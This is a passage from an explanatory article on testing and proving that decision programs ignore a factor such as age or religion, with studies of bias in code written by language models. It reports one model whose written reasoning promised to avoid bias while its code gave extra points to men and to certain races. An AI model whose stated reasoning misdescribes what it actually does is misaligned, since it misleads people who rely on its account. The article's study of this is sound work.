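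As described, the scanner would miss a program that looks up each gender's bonus in a table, because there is no condition to find. It would also flag a half-point gender bonus in a program that approves scores of 8 or more, even if scores before the bonus are whole numbers, so the bonus never changes a decision.

Some language models also write out their reasoning before the code, but reading the reasoning does not replace reading the program, because the two can contradict each other. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and avoid disadvantaging certain groups, then produced a function that gave an extra point to men and to applicants of certain races.

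### Changing only the factor

Running the program avoids the need to interpret its code. The tester takes a case, changes only the factor, and compares the two outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking how several outputs relate when nobody knows the right answer for any one of them. Rabbi and colleagues' tool, Solar, does this automatically. For a function that selects people suited to journalism, it creates a woman, a man and a transgender person with the same degree and skills, and checks that all three get the same result.

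If the outputs differ, the tester has found a witness pair. If they never differ, the conclusion depends on how many cases the tester tried and how the tester chose them.

Suppose we test the mixed loan program by drawing a score and an age group at random, then redrawing the group uniformly from all ten. The decision changes only if the score is 6 or 7, which has probability 0.2, and one of the two groups is among the six younger ones and the other among the four older ones, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The decision therefore flips in 0.2 × 0.48 = 9.6% of tests. The chance that it never flips in 30 such tests, leaving the dependence undetected, is 0.904³⁰, or about 5%.

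The chance of missing the dependence in 30 tests falls to about 0.1% if every test compares group 0 with group 9, because the decision then flips whenever the score is 6 or 7. But these tests would never catch a program that treats only the middle groups differently. Trying all ten groups for every case would catch it, but this takes ten runs per case. The 60 runs needed for 30 random pairs would then cover only six cases, and with the mixed program there is a 26% chance that none of the six has a score of 6 or 7.

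In practice, the tester doesn't know the flip rate and wants to infer something about it from a clean result. Let p be the probability that a random test flips the decision. The probability of n independent tests without a flip is

> (1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is greater than 3/n, the right-hand side is less than e^(−3), which is just under 0.05, so a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. After n tests without a flip, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 10% for 30 clean tests, 0.3% for 1,000, and three in a million for a million.

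The bound never reaches zero, and even a small bound can mean many people. For a lender with a million applicants a year, 1,000 clean tests are still consistent with about 3,000 applicants whose decisions would change if their age group were redrawn. The bound holds only if the test cases are random draws from the same population as the real applicants. If the lender tests on last year's customers and then starts advertising to pensioners, the bound no longer applies.

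Random testing is impractical for some programs. Suppose a loan program also reads a 32-bit account number, which can take 4,294,967,296 values. The program ignores age except for one account number, for which it refuses the four older age groups and approves the rest. If all account numbers are equally likely, a random test has about a one in nine billion chance of flipping the decision. A million tests would have roughly a 0.01% chance of finding the dependence, and a 95% chance would require about 27 billion tests.

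The rule of three isn't wrong in this case, since the flip rate is tiny, but a tiny flip rate doesn't mean that no witness pair exists. The difference can matter in practice because real data are rarely uniform. If the bank's software happens to enter the special value when an account number is missing, thousands of applicants might share it.

### Searching for a witness pair

Most random tests cover cases where the factor could not matter. A guided search uses the code, or the results of earlier runs, to pick cases where it is more likely to matter.

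The constants in the code are a good place to start. In the mixed program, taking a value on each side of every comparison gives scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 and groups 5 and 6. This makes four pairs of applicants, two of which are witness pairs. The same method immediately finds the program with the special account number, because the number is in the code.

Copying a critical value from the code into an input won't work if the program computes the value it tests. Suppose age matters only when an applicant's income minus three times their debt is exactly 1,200. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000 is at 10,000, which is 8,800 too high. A search can change the income or the debt a little, run the program again and keep the change if the gap has shrunk. Once the gap is zero, it tries different ages. This search works only if the condition can be nearly true. If the program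 scrambles the account number before testing it, getting closer to the right number doesn't reliably shrink the gap.

Another kind of search records the branch conditions that a run satisfied. It reverses one of them and uses an SMT solver to find an input that meets the new list, so the next run takes a different branch. A tester can also give the solver two copies of the program that share every input except the factor, and have it search for inputs that make their outputs differ. If the solver can show that no such inputs exist, this proves that the factor does not affect the program's output.

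If a guided search stops early without finding anything, no equivalent of the rule of three can bound the flip rate, even after a million cases, because the cases are not random draws from the applicants. It makes sense to use both methods, with a guided search to look for a witness pair and random tests to bound the flip rate if the search fails.

### Studies of code written by language models

Four studies from 2026 applied these methods to decision code written by language models. Three of them have come up already. The fourth is Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, which tested functions for judging credit risk, income and the risk that a defendant will reoffend. All four report how much of the code is "biased", but they count different things:

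| Study | Models tested | What counts as biased | Share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | Four, from 2023 and early 2024 | Any difference in output when one attribute changes | 28% to 61%, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) and an unspecified Gemini | A changed output for more than 10% of people in the data | 0% to 100%, depending on the attribute and model |
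| Bui and colleagues | Ten, from 2023 to August 2025 | A language model lists the attribute as an influence | 59% for if-statements, 88% for machine-learning code |
| Sun and colleagues | Nine open models, from 2023 to 2025 | The code gives different groups different points | 64% without reasoning, 40% with it |

Rabbi and colleagues' measure is the closest to the definition of dependence, because one witness pair is enough to count a function as dependent. They gave each model 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a social benefit or a university award, and collected five functions per task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, at 60.6% of the functions that ran, and CodeLlama 70B had the lowest, at 28.3%. These rates can change with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's rate to 65.2%.

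Chen and colleagues generated 100 functions for each setting and ran them on real records with one attribute changed. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, sex affected the results of 78% of its income functions and 21% of its credit functions by their measure. Race affected none of the income functions, but this zero results from the measure's 10% threshold, under which a credit function that changed its answer for 90 of the 1,000 people in the data would count as unbiased.

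Another of their figures suggests that race did have some effect. They calculated a score that equals 1 for a person whose result never changes with race and is lower otherwise. The average for the income functions was 0.998, so race apparently changed a few results. The data could also have supported a much stricter test. If a function's answer changed for none of the 1,000 credit records, its flip rate among similar applicants would be at most about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

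Their income data include a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex in a married man's record produces a female husband. A function that favours husbands and never reads the sex column would pass the test for sex.

Bui and colleagues studied a different kind of program, the machine-learning pipeline, which prepares data and trains a model on it. They gave language models 350 prompts based on seven datasets, and asked for either if-statements or a pipeline. According to their abstract, sensitive attributes appeared in 87.7% of cases for pipelines and 59.2% for if-statements, though the body of the paper gives slightly different averages of 88.3% and 58.7%. The language models were selective about which attributes they included. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, put 89.1% of the sensitive attributes into its pipelines, but only 11.0% of deliberately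 useless ones such as a person's favourite colour.

Including an attribute in a pipeline doesn't show that the trained model depends on it. If a pipeline trains a decision tree with race among the inputs, and race adds no information about repayment beyond what the other inputs provide, the tree may never test it. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may or may not be biased, depending on the training data. Finding out would have meant training a model with each pipeline and then changing the attribute, which they considered too resource-intensive. Their 88% therefore measures how often pipelines include a sensitive attribute that could influence decisions, and it doesn't show more dependence than the lower rates from tests that ran the code.

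The studies disagree about whether making a model reason before it writes code helps. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the average rate from 64% to 40%. In Rabbi and colleagues' tests, a prompt to think step by step and ensure fairness raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 60.6% to 72.7%, also raised the rate for one other model, and made little difference for the remaining two. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain which attributes were necessary and which to avoid, and the rate for sex in the income functions fell from 78% to 5%. The studies used different models, prompts and measures, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

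Part of the improvement in Sun and colleagues' study may also come from broken code. If a function is incomplete, the scanner may find no rule that favours a group and count it as unbiased. The researchers scored each function's quality with PyLint, which checks for errors and poor style. The four models whose bias rate fell most were also the four whose code quality fell most, by 24% to 70%. For the other five, the average bias rate only fell from 61% to 56%.

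Naming the attributes to avoid works better than a general request for fairness. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o which attribute was protected, no function crossed the 10% threshold for any attribute. Bui and colleagues found that a general instruction to avoid bias did little, while a list of forbidden attributes cut the rate for Qwen2.5 72B's pipelines from 78.7% to 2.9%. The same list lowered CodeGemma 7B's rate only from 98.8% to 76.2%.

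All the models in these four studies are now old, so the percentages are poor estimates for code that a current model would write. Apart from the unspecified Gemini, the newest is GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, and most are considerably older. Even for the models tested, a lender cannot use an average over hundreds of functions to determine whether the one function it plans to use depends on age.

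## How can one prove that an input never changes the decision?

Random tests can show that the factor rarely changes the decision, but showing that it never does requires a proof that covers every admissible input. Most of the methods come from computer security, where researchers have been trying since the 1970s to show that programs do not leak secrets.

### A definition from computer security

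*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference for shared computers. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To make this exact, they treated the computer as a machine that receives a sequence of commands, w, and shows each user some output. Write out(w, v) for what user v sees after the sequence w, and purge(w) for the same sequence with all the first group's commands deleted. The first group does not interfere with v if

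> out(w, v) = out(purge(w), v) for every sequence w.

For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start, and the commands that create or change it do not interfere with v. Then the computer must always report to v that the file doesn't exist, even after someone else has created it.

For a decision program, the factor corresponds to the secret, and the decision to what an outsider sees. There are no commands to delete, so we instead compare the decisions for two values of the factor. This gives the definition of noninterference used so far: P(g1, u) = P(g2, u) for all admissible values.

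Comparing age to a secret is helpful even though the lender may well know an applicant's age. Someone who sees the mixed loan program refuse an applicant with a score of 6 can work out that the applicant is in age group 6 or higher. If the score-only program makes the decision, someone who already knows the score can't learn anything about age from it.

### Putting two runs into one

Many claims about programs concern one run at a time. For example, a single approval of a 5 would refute the claim that the mixed program never approves a score below 6. Refuting noninterference requires a witness pair, which takes two runs. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty.

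In *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow*, Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk favour methods that analyse the code without running it. These methods also need no data about who applies.

Most verification tools were built for claims about single runs, but the two-copy search mentioned earlier gets around this. It puts both copies into one new program, so that one run of the new program is two runs of the old. This is known as self-composition. For the mixed program, the copies share the score but have separate age groups:

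```
inputs: g1, g2, score

if score >= 8: d1 = approve
else if score >= 6 and g1 < 6: d1 = approve
else: d1 = refuse

if score >= 8: d2 = approve
else if score >= 6 and g2 < 6: d2 = approve
else: d2 = refuse

claim: d1 = d2
```

The claim in the last line is about single runs of the new program, and it holds in all of them exactly when the mixed program satisfies noninterference. To check it, a tool translates the program into a logical formula and gives the formula to an SMT solver. If d1 and d2 are true for an approval and false for a refusal, the formula is:

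```
0 <= g1 <= 9  and  0 <= g2 <= 9  and  1 <= score <= 10
and d1 = (score >= 8 or (score >= 6 and g1 < 6))
and d2 = (score >= 8 or (score >= 6 and g2 < 6))
and d1 ≠ d2
```

The first line describes the admissible inputs, the next two describe the copies, and the last requires their decisions to differ. Any values that satisfy all four lines are a witness pair.

For the mixed program, the solver returns "satisfiable" with an example such as g1 = 5, g2 = 6 and score = 6, which anyone can check by running the program on both applicants. For the score-only program, the two middle lines become d1 = (score >= 8) and d2 = (score >= 8). Since d1 and d2 can't differ, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves noninterference.

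The solver also gives the right answer for the program that tests the group and then approves scores of 8 and above either way. Its decision is

> (group >= 6 and score >= 8) or (group < 6 and score >= 8).

Since every group is either at least 6 or below 6, this is equivalent to score >= 8, and the solver again answers "unsatisfiable".

This method is sound if the formula describes the program correctly. For programs like these, with no loops and only simple arithmetic, it is also complete, because the solver will eventually find a witness pair or prove that none exists. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) calls these guarantees highly desirable, but adds that solvers often scale less well to large models than methods based purely on optimisation. A solver may run out of time or, with harder arithmetic, return "unknown". Neither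 outcome is evidence for or against dependence.

A witness pair is easy to check, but an "unsatisfiable" result is only as reliable as the solver and the translation. For example, dividing −7 by 2 as whole numbers gives −4 in Python and −3 in Java. If the translator applies the wrong rule, the proof applies to a slightly different program from the one the bank runs.

### Following the factor through the code

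Dependence tracking is usually much cheaper, because it ignores most of what the program computes. The tool marks the factor, then marks everything that might carry information from it, using two rules:

1. If a calculation uses a marked value, mark its result.
2. If a branch tests a marked value, mark every variable that either side of the branch sets.

If the output is still unmarked at the end, the tool certifies the program.

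The second rule is easy to overlook. Here is the mixed program again, in a different form:

```
cutoff = 6
if group >= 6: cutoff = 8
if score >= cutoff: approve
else: refuse
```

The cutoff is always 6 or 8, and the program never copies or calculates either number from the group, so a tool with only the first rule would leave the cutoff unmarked and certify the program. But the cutoff reveals whether the applicant is in group 6 or higher. Security researchers call this an implicit flow because the information travels through the choice of branch. The second rule marks the cutoff, so the decision is marked too.

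A tool that tracks marks during a run, instead of analysing the code, can miss an implicit flow even if it applies a version of the second rule. In a run with group 5, the program skips the assignment of 8, so a tool that marks variables only when the program sets them leaves the cutoff unmarked. It would report that age had no influence on this applicant, although an applicant in group 6 with the same score might get a different decision. Analysing the code avoids this error because the analysis considers both sides of the branch.

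Now suppose the bank decides to stop favouring younger applicants, and a programmer edits the numbers without removing the test:

```
if group >= 6: cutoff = 8
else: cutoff = 8
if score >= cutoff: approve
else: refuse
```

This program is equivalent to the score-only program, but the tool still marks the cutoff and raises an alarm. It doesn't compare the two values, so it can't detect that they are equal.

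Dependence tracking is therefore sound if it covers every route that information can take, but it is not complete. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that methods based on what might flow where leave users to analyze many cases that can't actually occur.

A tool that follows the order of the lines raises fewer false alarms than one that gives each variable a single mark for the whole program. If a program stores the group in a variable and then replaces it with the score, the first tool can remove the mark at that point. The difference matters most in programs that reuse variables for different purposes.

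### Writing a proof

The third approach is to prove noninterference step by step from the rules of the programming language. Teuber and Beckert do this with KeY, a tool for Java programs that automates part of the proof and lets a person guide the rest. The properties they give it to prove include the noninterference of the score-only program.

For a program that short, a solver is enough. Deductive proof becomes useful when a program has a loop. Suppose a bank used to count late payments double for older applicants, and someone later changed the 2 to a 1:

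```
missed = 0
for each payment in history:
    if group >= 6: weight = 1
    else: weight = 1
    if payment was late: missed = missed + weight
if missed >= 3: refuse
else: approve
```

The decision no longer depends on age, but the three methods give different results.

Dependence tracking goes through the loop repeatedly until no new marks appear. This always ends, because the number of variables is finite. Here it marks the weight, then the number of missed payments, then the decision, so it raises a false alarm.

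For self-composition, a tool normally has to replace the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, because the solver's formula has no loops. With 24 copies, a result of "unsatisfiable" proves noninterference for histories of up to 24 payments. That is enough if the bank never stores more than 24. Otherwise, a program that starts to use age at the 25th payment would still pass.

A deductive proof can cover histories of any length. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each repetition. A suitable invariant here is that, after the same number of payments, "missed" has the same value in both runs. The proof then has three steps:

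1. Before the first payment, "missed" is 0 in both runs.
2. If "missed" is equal in both runs before a payment, it is equal afterwards. Both runs read the same payment, and the weight is 1 in each.
3. When the loop ends, both runs have therefore reached the same total, so they give the same decision.

Someone has to find the invariant, although tools can often suggest one. Another invariant of this loop is that "missed" is never negative, but it doesn't help because it doesn't show whether the two runs agree. A proof that uses only that invariant will fail even though the program is independent of age.

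A deductive proof is sound as long as the tool's rules match the semantics of the programming language. The method is incomplete in practice, since a failed attempt can mean either that the program depends on the factor or that nobody has found the right invariant.

It makes sense to try dependence tracking first because it takes the least work. If it certifies the program, no further check is needed. If it flags a possible dependence, a solver can look for a witness pair. A person needs to write a proof only if the solver neither finds a pair nor shows that none exists.

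### Memory and rounding

Programs in languages like Java and Python store data in objects, and one object can have several names. A program might save a cutoff under the name "profile" and later read it under the name "applicant record". A dependence tracker that treats these names as separate objects will lose the cutoff's mark. Sound trackers therefore first work out which names could refer to the same object and treat them as the same unless that can be ruled out, which leads to more false alarms.

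In self-composition, each copy of the program needs its own copy of the data. For example, the loan program might delete each payment from the history after reading it. If both copies shared one history, the second would read an empty one and might approve an applicant whom the first refused. The solver would then report a witness pair that no two real runs could produce. Anyone writing a deductive proof faces the same problem, and usually handles it by specifying which objects each part of the program may change.

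A proof that is correct in ordinary arithmetic can be wrong for the running program, because the program rounds its numbers. Suppose a program adds three risk charges, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and refuses anyone whose total is more than 0.6. For younger applicants it computes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, and for older ones 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In ordinary arithmetic, both totals are 0.6, so the program would approve everyone.

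Computers usually store such numbers in binary with limited precision. In the standard 64-bit format, the first total is 0.6000000000000001 and the second is 0.6, so the program refuses all the younger applicants. A solver that uses exact real numbers would certify this program, while one that models the stored bits would find the witness pair, though such solvers are generally slower. The same choice of arithmetic applies to deductive tools.

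Whole numbers can go wrong in a similar way, since adding 1 to the largest ordinary Java integer, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648.

Dependence tracking doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use numerical values. It flags the risk-charge program, which is correct in this case.

### The German wage-tax program

The largest proof in Teuber and Beckert's paper is about the German wage-tax program mentioned earlier, which needs an employee's religion only for church tax. If the program deducts too much, employees may wait more than a year to get the excess back, and may never get it if they don't file a tax return.

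The Federal Ministry of Finance publishes the calculation as 26 pages of flowcharts and as about 1,500 lines of Java. The Java program keeps all its data in variables that every part of the code can change, so an error in one part could easily affect another.

Testing every combination of the 35 inputs was impossible. Twenty-one of them can be any integer, and if these are 32-bit Java integers, they alone have about 10^202 combinations.

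Teuber and Beckert instead used Joana, a tool that tracks dependences through Java programs. It proved fully automatically that religion does not affect the wage tax in any of the versions from 2015 to 2023. Church tax does depend on religion, as the law intends, so a sound tool has to raise an alarm when it checks that output.

Dependence tracking is prone to false alarms, so it is encouraging that Joana raised none on such untidy code. The method can succeed only if the code keeps calculations that use the factor separate from the output in question, and the tax program evidently does this for religion. If the program had mixed religion into the wage tax and then cancelled the effect, Joana would probably have raised a false alarm, and someone would have had to examine the code or write a proof.

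The proof covers the Java program but not the flowcharts or any payroll software that a company writes from them. Goguen and Meseguer likewise pointed out that, for a secure computer, someone must verify both the design and that the code follows it.

### Are there similar proofs about learned programs?

People wrote the tax program and had good reason to keep church tax separate from wage tax, but nothing similar makes a learning algorithm keep its calculations separate.

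The closest equivalents for learned models concern tree ensembles, which contain many decision trees, often a hundred or more. Each tree contributes a number, and the sum determines the decision. Ahmad and colleagues look for a witness pair, two inputs that differ only in chosen features and get different decisions. They translate this search into constraints on yes-or-no variables and give these to a solver.

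Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small trees that take three inputs and recommend a television show when their total is 0 or more. For the inputs (6, 2, 14) the total is −1.1, and changing the third input to 17 raises it to 0.7. For (6, 4, 14) the total is 10.1, and changing the first input to 8 lowers it to −9.9. Both are witness pairs, but they consider the second more interesting because the model switches from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no.

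Their tool can therefore ignore pairs in which either total is close to 0. It converts each total t into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and counts a pair only if one probability is at least 0.5 + p and the other is at most 0.5 − p. The first pair has probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.67, so it counts if p is 0.1 but not if p is 0.3. This is a sensible way to find the worst cases, but if the tool finds no pair with p = 0.3, the model may still depend on the input, so p has to be 0 to prove noninterference.

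In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a follow-up tool called SViM on 36 ensembles. They report that it can handle ensembles of up to 800 trees with a depth of 8. It also supports more than two possible decisions.

Varshney and colleagues were concerned that solvers often return witness pairs unlike any real case. For an ensemble that recognises handwritten digits, one pair was two shapeless blobs, classified as a 3 and an 8. They therefore steered the search towards inputs that resemble the data. One version does this by excluding regions where data are sparse.

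Excluding sparse regions from the search makes the witness pairs more useful, but if the search then finds nothing, the result doesn't cover those regions. A lender with few older customers would have to be careful, because the excluded regions might contain the applicants the check should protect.

Proving that an input never changes the decision is harder for neural networks. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method for neural networks that certifies some inputs as fair and others as unfair, then stops after a set number of rounds and leaves the rest undecided.

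No one seems to have published an equivalent of the wage-tax proof for decision code written by language models. The four studies in the previous section tested the code, scanned it for patterns or had another language model read it. Bastani and colleagues did use a solver on a learned tree, but they proved that the tree never loses at Pong, not that it ignores an input.

Beckert and colleagues write that existing tools mostly handle programs in conventional programming languages and are mostly unsuitable for programs based on machine learning. The tools may still work on learned programs that are ordinary code. If a language model writes a loan program in Java, Joana can analyse it as it does the tax program. But much of the generated code is in Python, and Joana and KeY are for Java, so someone would have to translate the code or use a different tool.

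Dependence tracking works less well on code that loads a trained model. In the earlier rule "approve if score − w × group is at least 6", an optimiser chooses w. A tracker marks the result as dependent on the group because the calculation uses it, even if w is 0. A solver can certify the program when w is 0, but only if its formula includes the learned value of w. The same applies to a model with thousands of learned numbers, but the formula is much larger.

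### Permitted exceptions

Noninterference is often too strict. A program that checks passwords has to reveal whether a guess is right, and this is information about the secret password. Similarly, Beckert and colleagues suggest that a lender might be justified in asking whether an applicant will repay a loan before retirement. The program then depends on age, but perhaps only through the condition

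> age + duration ≤ retirement age.

Suppose the loan runs for 10 years and the retirement age is 67. Applicants aged 50 and 57 both meet the condition, so a program that uses age only in this condition must give them the same decision if their other inputs are the same. It may decide differently for a 58-year-old, who does not meet the condition.

Teuber and Beckert call this restricted information flow. Someone defines a function R that sorts all inputs into classes, and the requirement is:

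> If R(g1, u) = R(g2, u), then P(g1, u) = P(g2, u).

This adds only the line R(g1, u) = R(g2, u) to the solver's earlier formula. In the mixed program, we can put applicants in groups 6 to 9 with a score of 6 or 7 into one class and everyone else into another. Two applicants with a score of 6 then share a class only if both are in groups 0 to 5 or both are in groups 6 to 9. The program treats them alike in either case, so the solver finds no violation. Teuber and Beckert report that KeY can prove this too.

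They also describe a looser version, conditional information flow, in which someone specifies a set of exempt cases. The program must ignore the factor whenever neither applicant is exempt, but it can do anything among exempt applicants.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose the exemption covers groups 6 to 9 with a score of 6 or 7, but the program refuses only groups 8 and 9 at those scores. The program satisfies the conditional version, because every applicant it refuses because of age is exempt. But it violates the restricted version, because groups 7 and 8 are in the same class but get different decisions.

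Either kind of proof shows little if the exception is badly chosen. In the mixed program, the classes describe what the program already does. Any program passes the restricted check if R is the program itself, because inputs in the same class then have the same decision by definition. A lender could therefore write the exception after seeing the program fail and be certain to pass.

Beckert and colleagues therefore recommend that people decide which exceptions are justified before anyone writes the program. For a learned program, this would mean deciding before the search begins. Goguen and Meseguer also thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt part of a system from the rules, and preferred precise rules about what that part may do.

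### Exceptions and approval rates

A proof of noninterference compares individuals, but regulators often compare groups. The simplest group standard is demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in every group.

Noninterference guarantees demographic parity if the factor is statistically independent of the other inputs. For example, if all ten scores are equally common in every age group, the score-only program approves 30% of each group. If scores differ between age groups, approval rates can differ too, even though the program doesn't use age.

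Teuber and Beckert originally claimed a similar result for exceptions. They stated that a program with restricted information flow satisfies conditional demographic parity, meaning that within each class, every group has the same approval rate. Marco Favier found a counterexample, which Teuber and Beckert published in a corrigendum to the extended version of their paper. The conference version contains the original claim without the correction.

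The counterexample has two groups, A and B, and one other input that is either true or false. All four combinations are equally common. The classes and decisions are as follows:

| Group | Other input true | Other input false |
|---|---|---|
| A | class 0, approve | class 1, approve |
| B | class 1, refuse | class 0, refuse |

Restricted information flow compares only people who are in the same class and have the same other input. A member of A and a member of B with the same other input are always in different classes, so it never compares them. The program therefore passes, even though in both classes it approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B.

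The original proof did not account for the fact that looking at only one class can change the mix of other inputs in each group. In class 0, everyone in A has the value true and everyone in B has the value false, although the two groups have the same mix overall.

The mixed loan program is also a counterexample. Suppose all scores are equally common in every age group, and consider the class of everyone outside the exception. In groups 0 to 5, this class includes all ten scores, and the program approves five of them (6 to 10). In groups 6 to 9, the class excludes scores 6 and 7, and the program approves three of the remaining eight. The approval rates are therefore 50% and 37.5%, even though the program satisfies restricted information flow.

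In the corrigendum, Teuber and Beckert withdrew their sections on restricted and conditional information flow. Their results on noninterference without exceptions still hold. The definitions in the withdrawn sections still make sense as requirements about pairs of applicants, and a solver can check them. But a lender that passes such a check cannot conclude anything about approval rates.

The claim about rates does hold if the exception depends only on the other inputs and these are independent of the factor. Suppose the bank exempts all applicants with a score of 6 or 7, whatever their age. The remaining applicants in every age group then have the same eight scores, and the program approves 37.5% of each group. But the guarantee no longer covers applicants with a score of 6 or 7, the only scores at which the program uses age.

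## For which kinds of program can the question be answered exactly and quickly?

A solver can answer the question for any program without loops that uses only simple arithmetic, but this may take years. For some kinds of program, a method exists that always gives the exact answer quickly. Computer scientists usually call a method quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size, such as its square. Trying every combination of yes-or-no inputs isn't quick in this sense, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations.

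### Checking independence by comparing two programs

If a program ignores the factor, fixing the factor at one value changes nothing. Capdevielle and Cifuentes use this to turn a question about one program into a comparison of two. Write P_b for the program P with the factor fixed at b, so that P_b(g, u) = P(b, u). If all combinations of inputs are admissible, then:

> P does not depend on the factor exactly when P and P_b give the same output for every input.

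Trying one value of b is enough, because if every group gets the same decision as group b, all groups get the same decision.

With the group fixed at 0, the mixed loan program becomes "approve if score >= 6". The original program gives a different decision for group 6 and score 6, so (0, 6) and (6, 6) are a witness pair. Any input for which P and P_b give different decisions yields a witness pair this way.

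The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a bank has rewritten its loan program and wants to know whether the new version makes the same decisions as the old one. It can join them with a switch:

```
if switch is on: run the old version
else: run the new version
```

The joint program depends on the switch exactly when the two versions disagree about some applicant. A quick check for independence would therefore also quickly tell us whether two programs always agree.

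Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that checking independence reduces to comparing two programs, and that comparing two programs reduces to checking independence, each under a condition on the language. The first reduction requires that fixing an input gives another program of the same kind. The second requires that the language can join two programs with a switch without making them much larger. Decision trees meet both conditions.

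### Comparing the leaves of a tree

For a decision tree, there is a simple method that works directly on the leaves. Written as a tree, the mixed program has four:

| Leaf | Score | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 or more | any | approve |
| B | 6 or 7 | below 6 | approve |
| C | 6 or 7 | 6 or more | refuse |
| D | below 6 | any | refuse |

The method has three steps:

1. List every pair of leaves with different decisions.
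2. Drop the conditions on the factor.
3. For each pair, check whether the remaining conditions of both leaves can hold together.

Here the pairs are A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. Once we drop the group, only B and C are compatible, because both allow scores of 6 and 7. We get a witness pair by picking a score that both allow, such as 6, and a group that fits each leaf, such as 5 for B and 6 for C.

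The method cannot miss a witness pair. The two applicants reach leaves with different decisions but share every input except the factor, so their shared inputs satisfy the remaining conditions of both leaves. The method also raises no false alarms if we first discard any leaf that no applicant can reach, such as one that requires both "group < 3" and "group >= 5".

Comparing leaves also gives the right answer for the earlier program with a useless age test. Every leaf that approves requires a score of at least 8, and every leaf that refuses requires a score below 8, so no pair is compatible.

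A tree with L leaves has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of leaves, so doubling the number of leaves roughly quadruples the work. Checking a pair only requires comparing two ranges for each input. VIPER's tree for the running robot has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are leaves. That makes about 12 million pairs, which is too many to check by hand but easy for a computer.

The method needs a change if a test combines several inputs, as in ProRL's scheduling program, where each test is a weighted sum. Dropping the conditions on the share of free machines would also drop everything else in the sum. Instead, a checker can give each leaf in a pair its own copy of the factor and make the two leaves share the other inputs. If the inputs are real numbers, each pair of leaves becomes a linear programming problem, a set of inequalities between weighted sums, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. ProRL's program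 has three leaves, so only three pairs need checking.

Complicated rules about which inputs are admissible can make even a tiny tree hard to check. For example, a tree that approves age groups 6 and above and refuses the rest, whatever the other inputs are, depends on age as long as at least one combination of the other inputs is admissible. If the rules can be any logical formula, finding out whether such a combination exists can be as hard as Boolean satisfiability, which has no known efficient algorithm. Simple limits on each input, such as scores from 1 to 10, don't cause this difficulty.

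### How the form of a program affects the difficulty

The same decisions can be easy to check in one form and hard in another:

| Form | Description | Is there a quick, exact check? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Each path of tests ends in its own leaf | Yes |
| Ordered binary decision diagram | Paths can merge, and all test the inputs in the same order | Yes |
| Free binary decision diagram | Paths can merge and use different orders, but never test an input twice | Unknown, but a randomised check is quick |
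| d-DNNF | A formula in which parts joined by "and" share no inputs, and at most one of the parts joined by "or" can be true | Unknown, but a randomised check is quick |
| Disjunctive normal form | A list of rules, each sufficient for approval | Probably not (coNP-complete) |
| Sum of many trees | Each tree adds a number to a total | Probably not (coNP-complete) |
| Unrestricted program | Code with loops and no limit on its inputs | No method works for every program (undecidable) |

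Certifying independence is coNP-complete if a witness pair is always easy to check but a fast method for ruling out all pairs would also solve a large class of difficult problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

A list of sufficient rules may be the most readable form in the table, but it is hard to check. Suppose a bank adds the rule "approve if the applicant is in age group 6 or higher" to a long list of approval rules. The program now depends on age exactly when some younger applicant meets none of the other rules. To certify that the program doesn't depend on age, a checker would have to show that every applicant already meets at least one of the other rules.

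One could rewrite the list as a tree and compare leaves, but the tree may be enormous. For example, a list might have 30 rules of the form "a1 and b1", "a2 and b2" and so on, with 60 different yes-or-no inputs. Just over a billion (2^30) possible applicants fail exactly one half of each rule, and the program refuses them all. A tree must test the failed half of every rule before it can refuse, so each of these applicants needs a separate leaf.

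An ordered diagram can do the same job with 60 tests. It tests a1 and then b1, moves on to a2 if either fails, and so on. The paths merge at a2 because it no longer matters which half failed. But if the diagram tests all the a's first, it needs about a billion nodes to keep track of which ones were true. Ordered diagrams are quick to check relative to their own size, but a program may not have a small one.

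Comparing two ordered decision diagrams is easy because each function has only one smallest diagram for a given order of the inputs. To test whether a program relies on a factor, a checker can set the factor to a fixed value, reduce the resulting diagram to its smallest form, and check whether it matches the smallest diagram of the original program.

Free diagrams have no such standard form, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes list the question for them as open. But Blum, Chandra and Wegman found a quick randomised comparison in 1980. It treats yes-or-no inputs as if they could be any number. An approving leaf has the value 1 and a refusing leaf 0. A test of x that leads to p if x is true and to q if it is false has the value

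> x·p + (1 − x)·q.

For the rule "approve if x or y", a diagram that tests x first has the value x + (1 − x)·y, and one that tests y first has y + (1 − y)·x. Both simplify to x + y − xy, so both give −7 when x = 3 and y = 5. The rule "approve if x and y" has the value xy, which is 15 for the same x and y.

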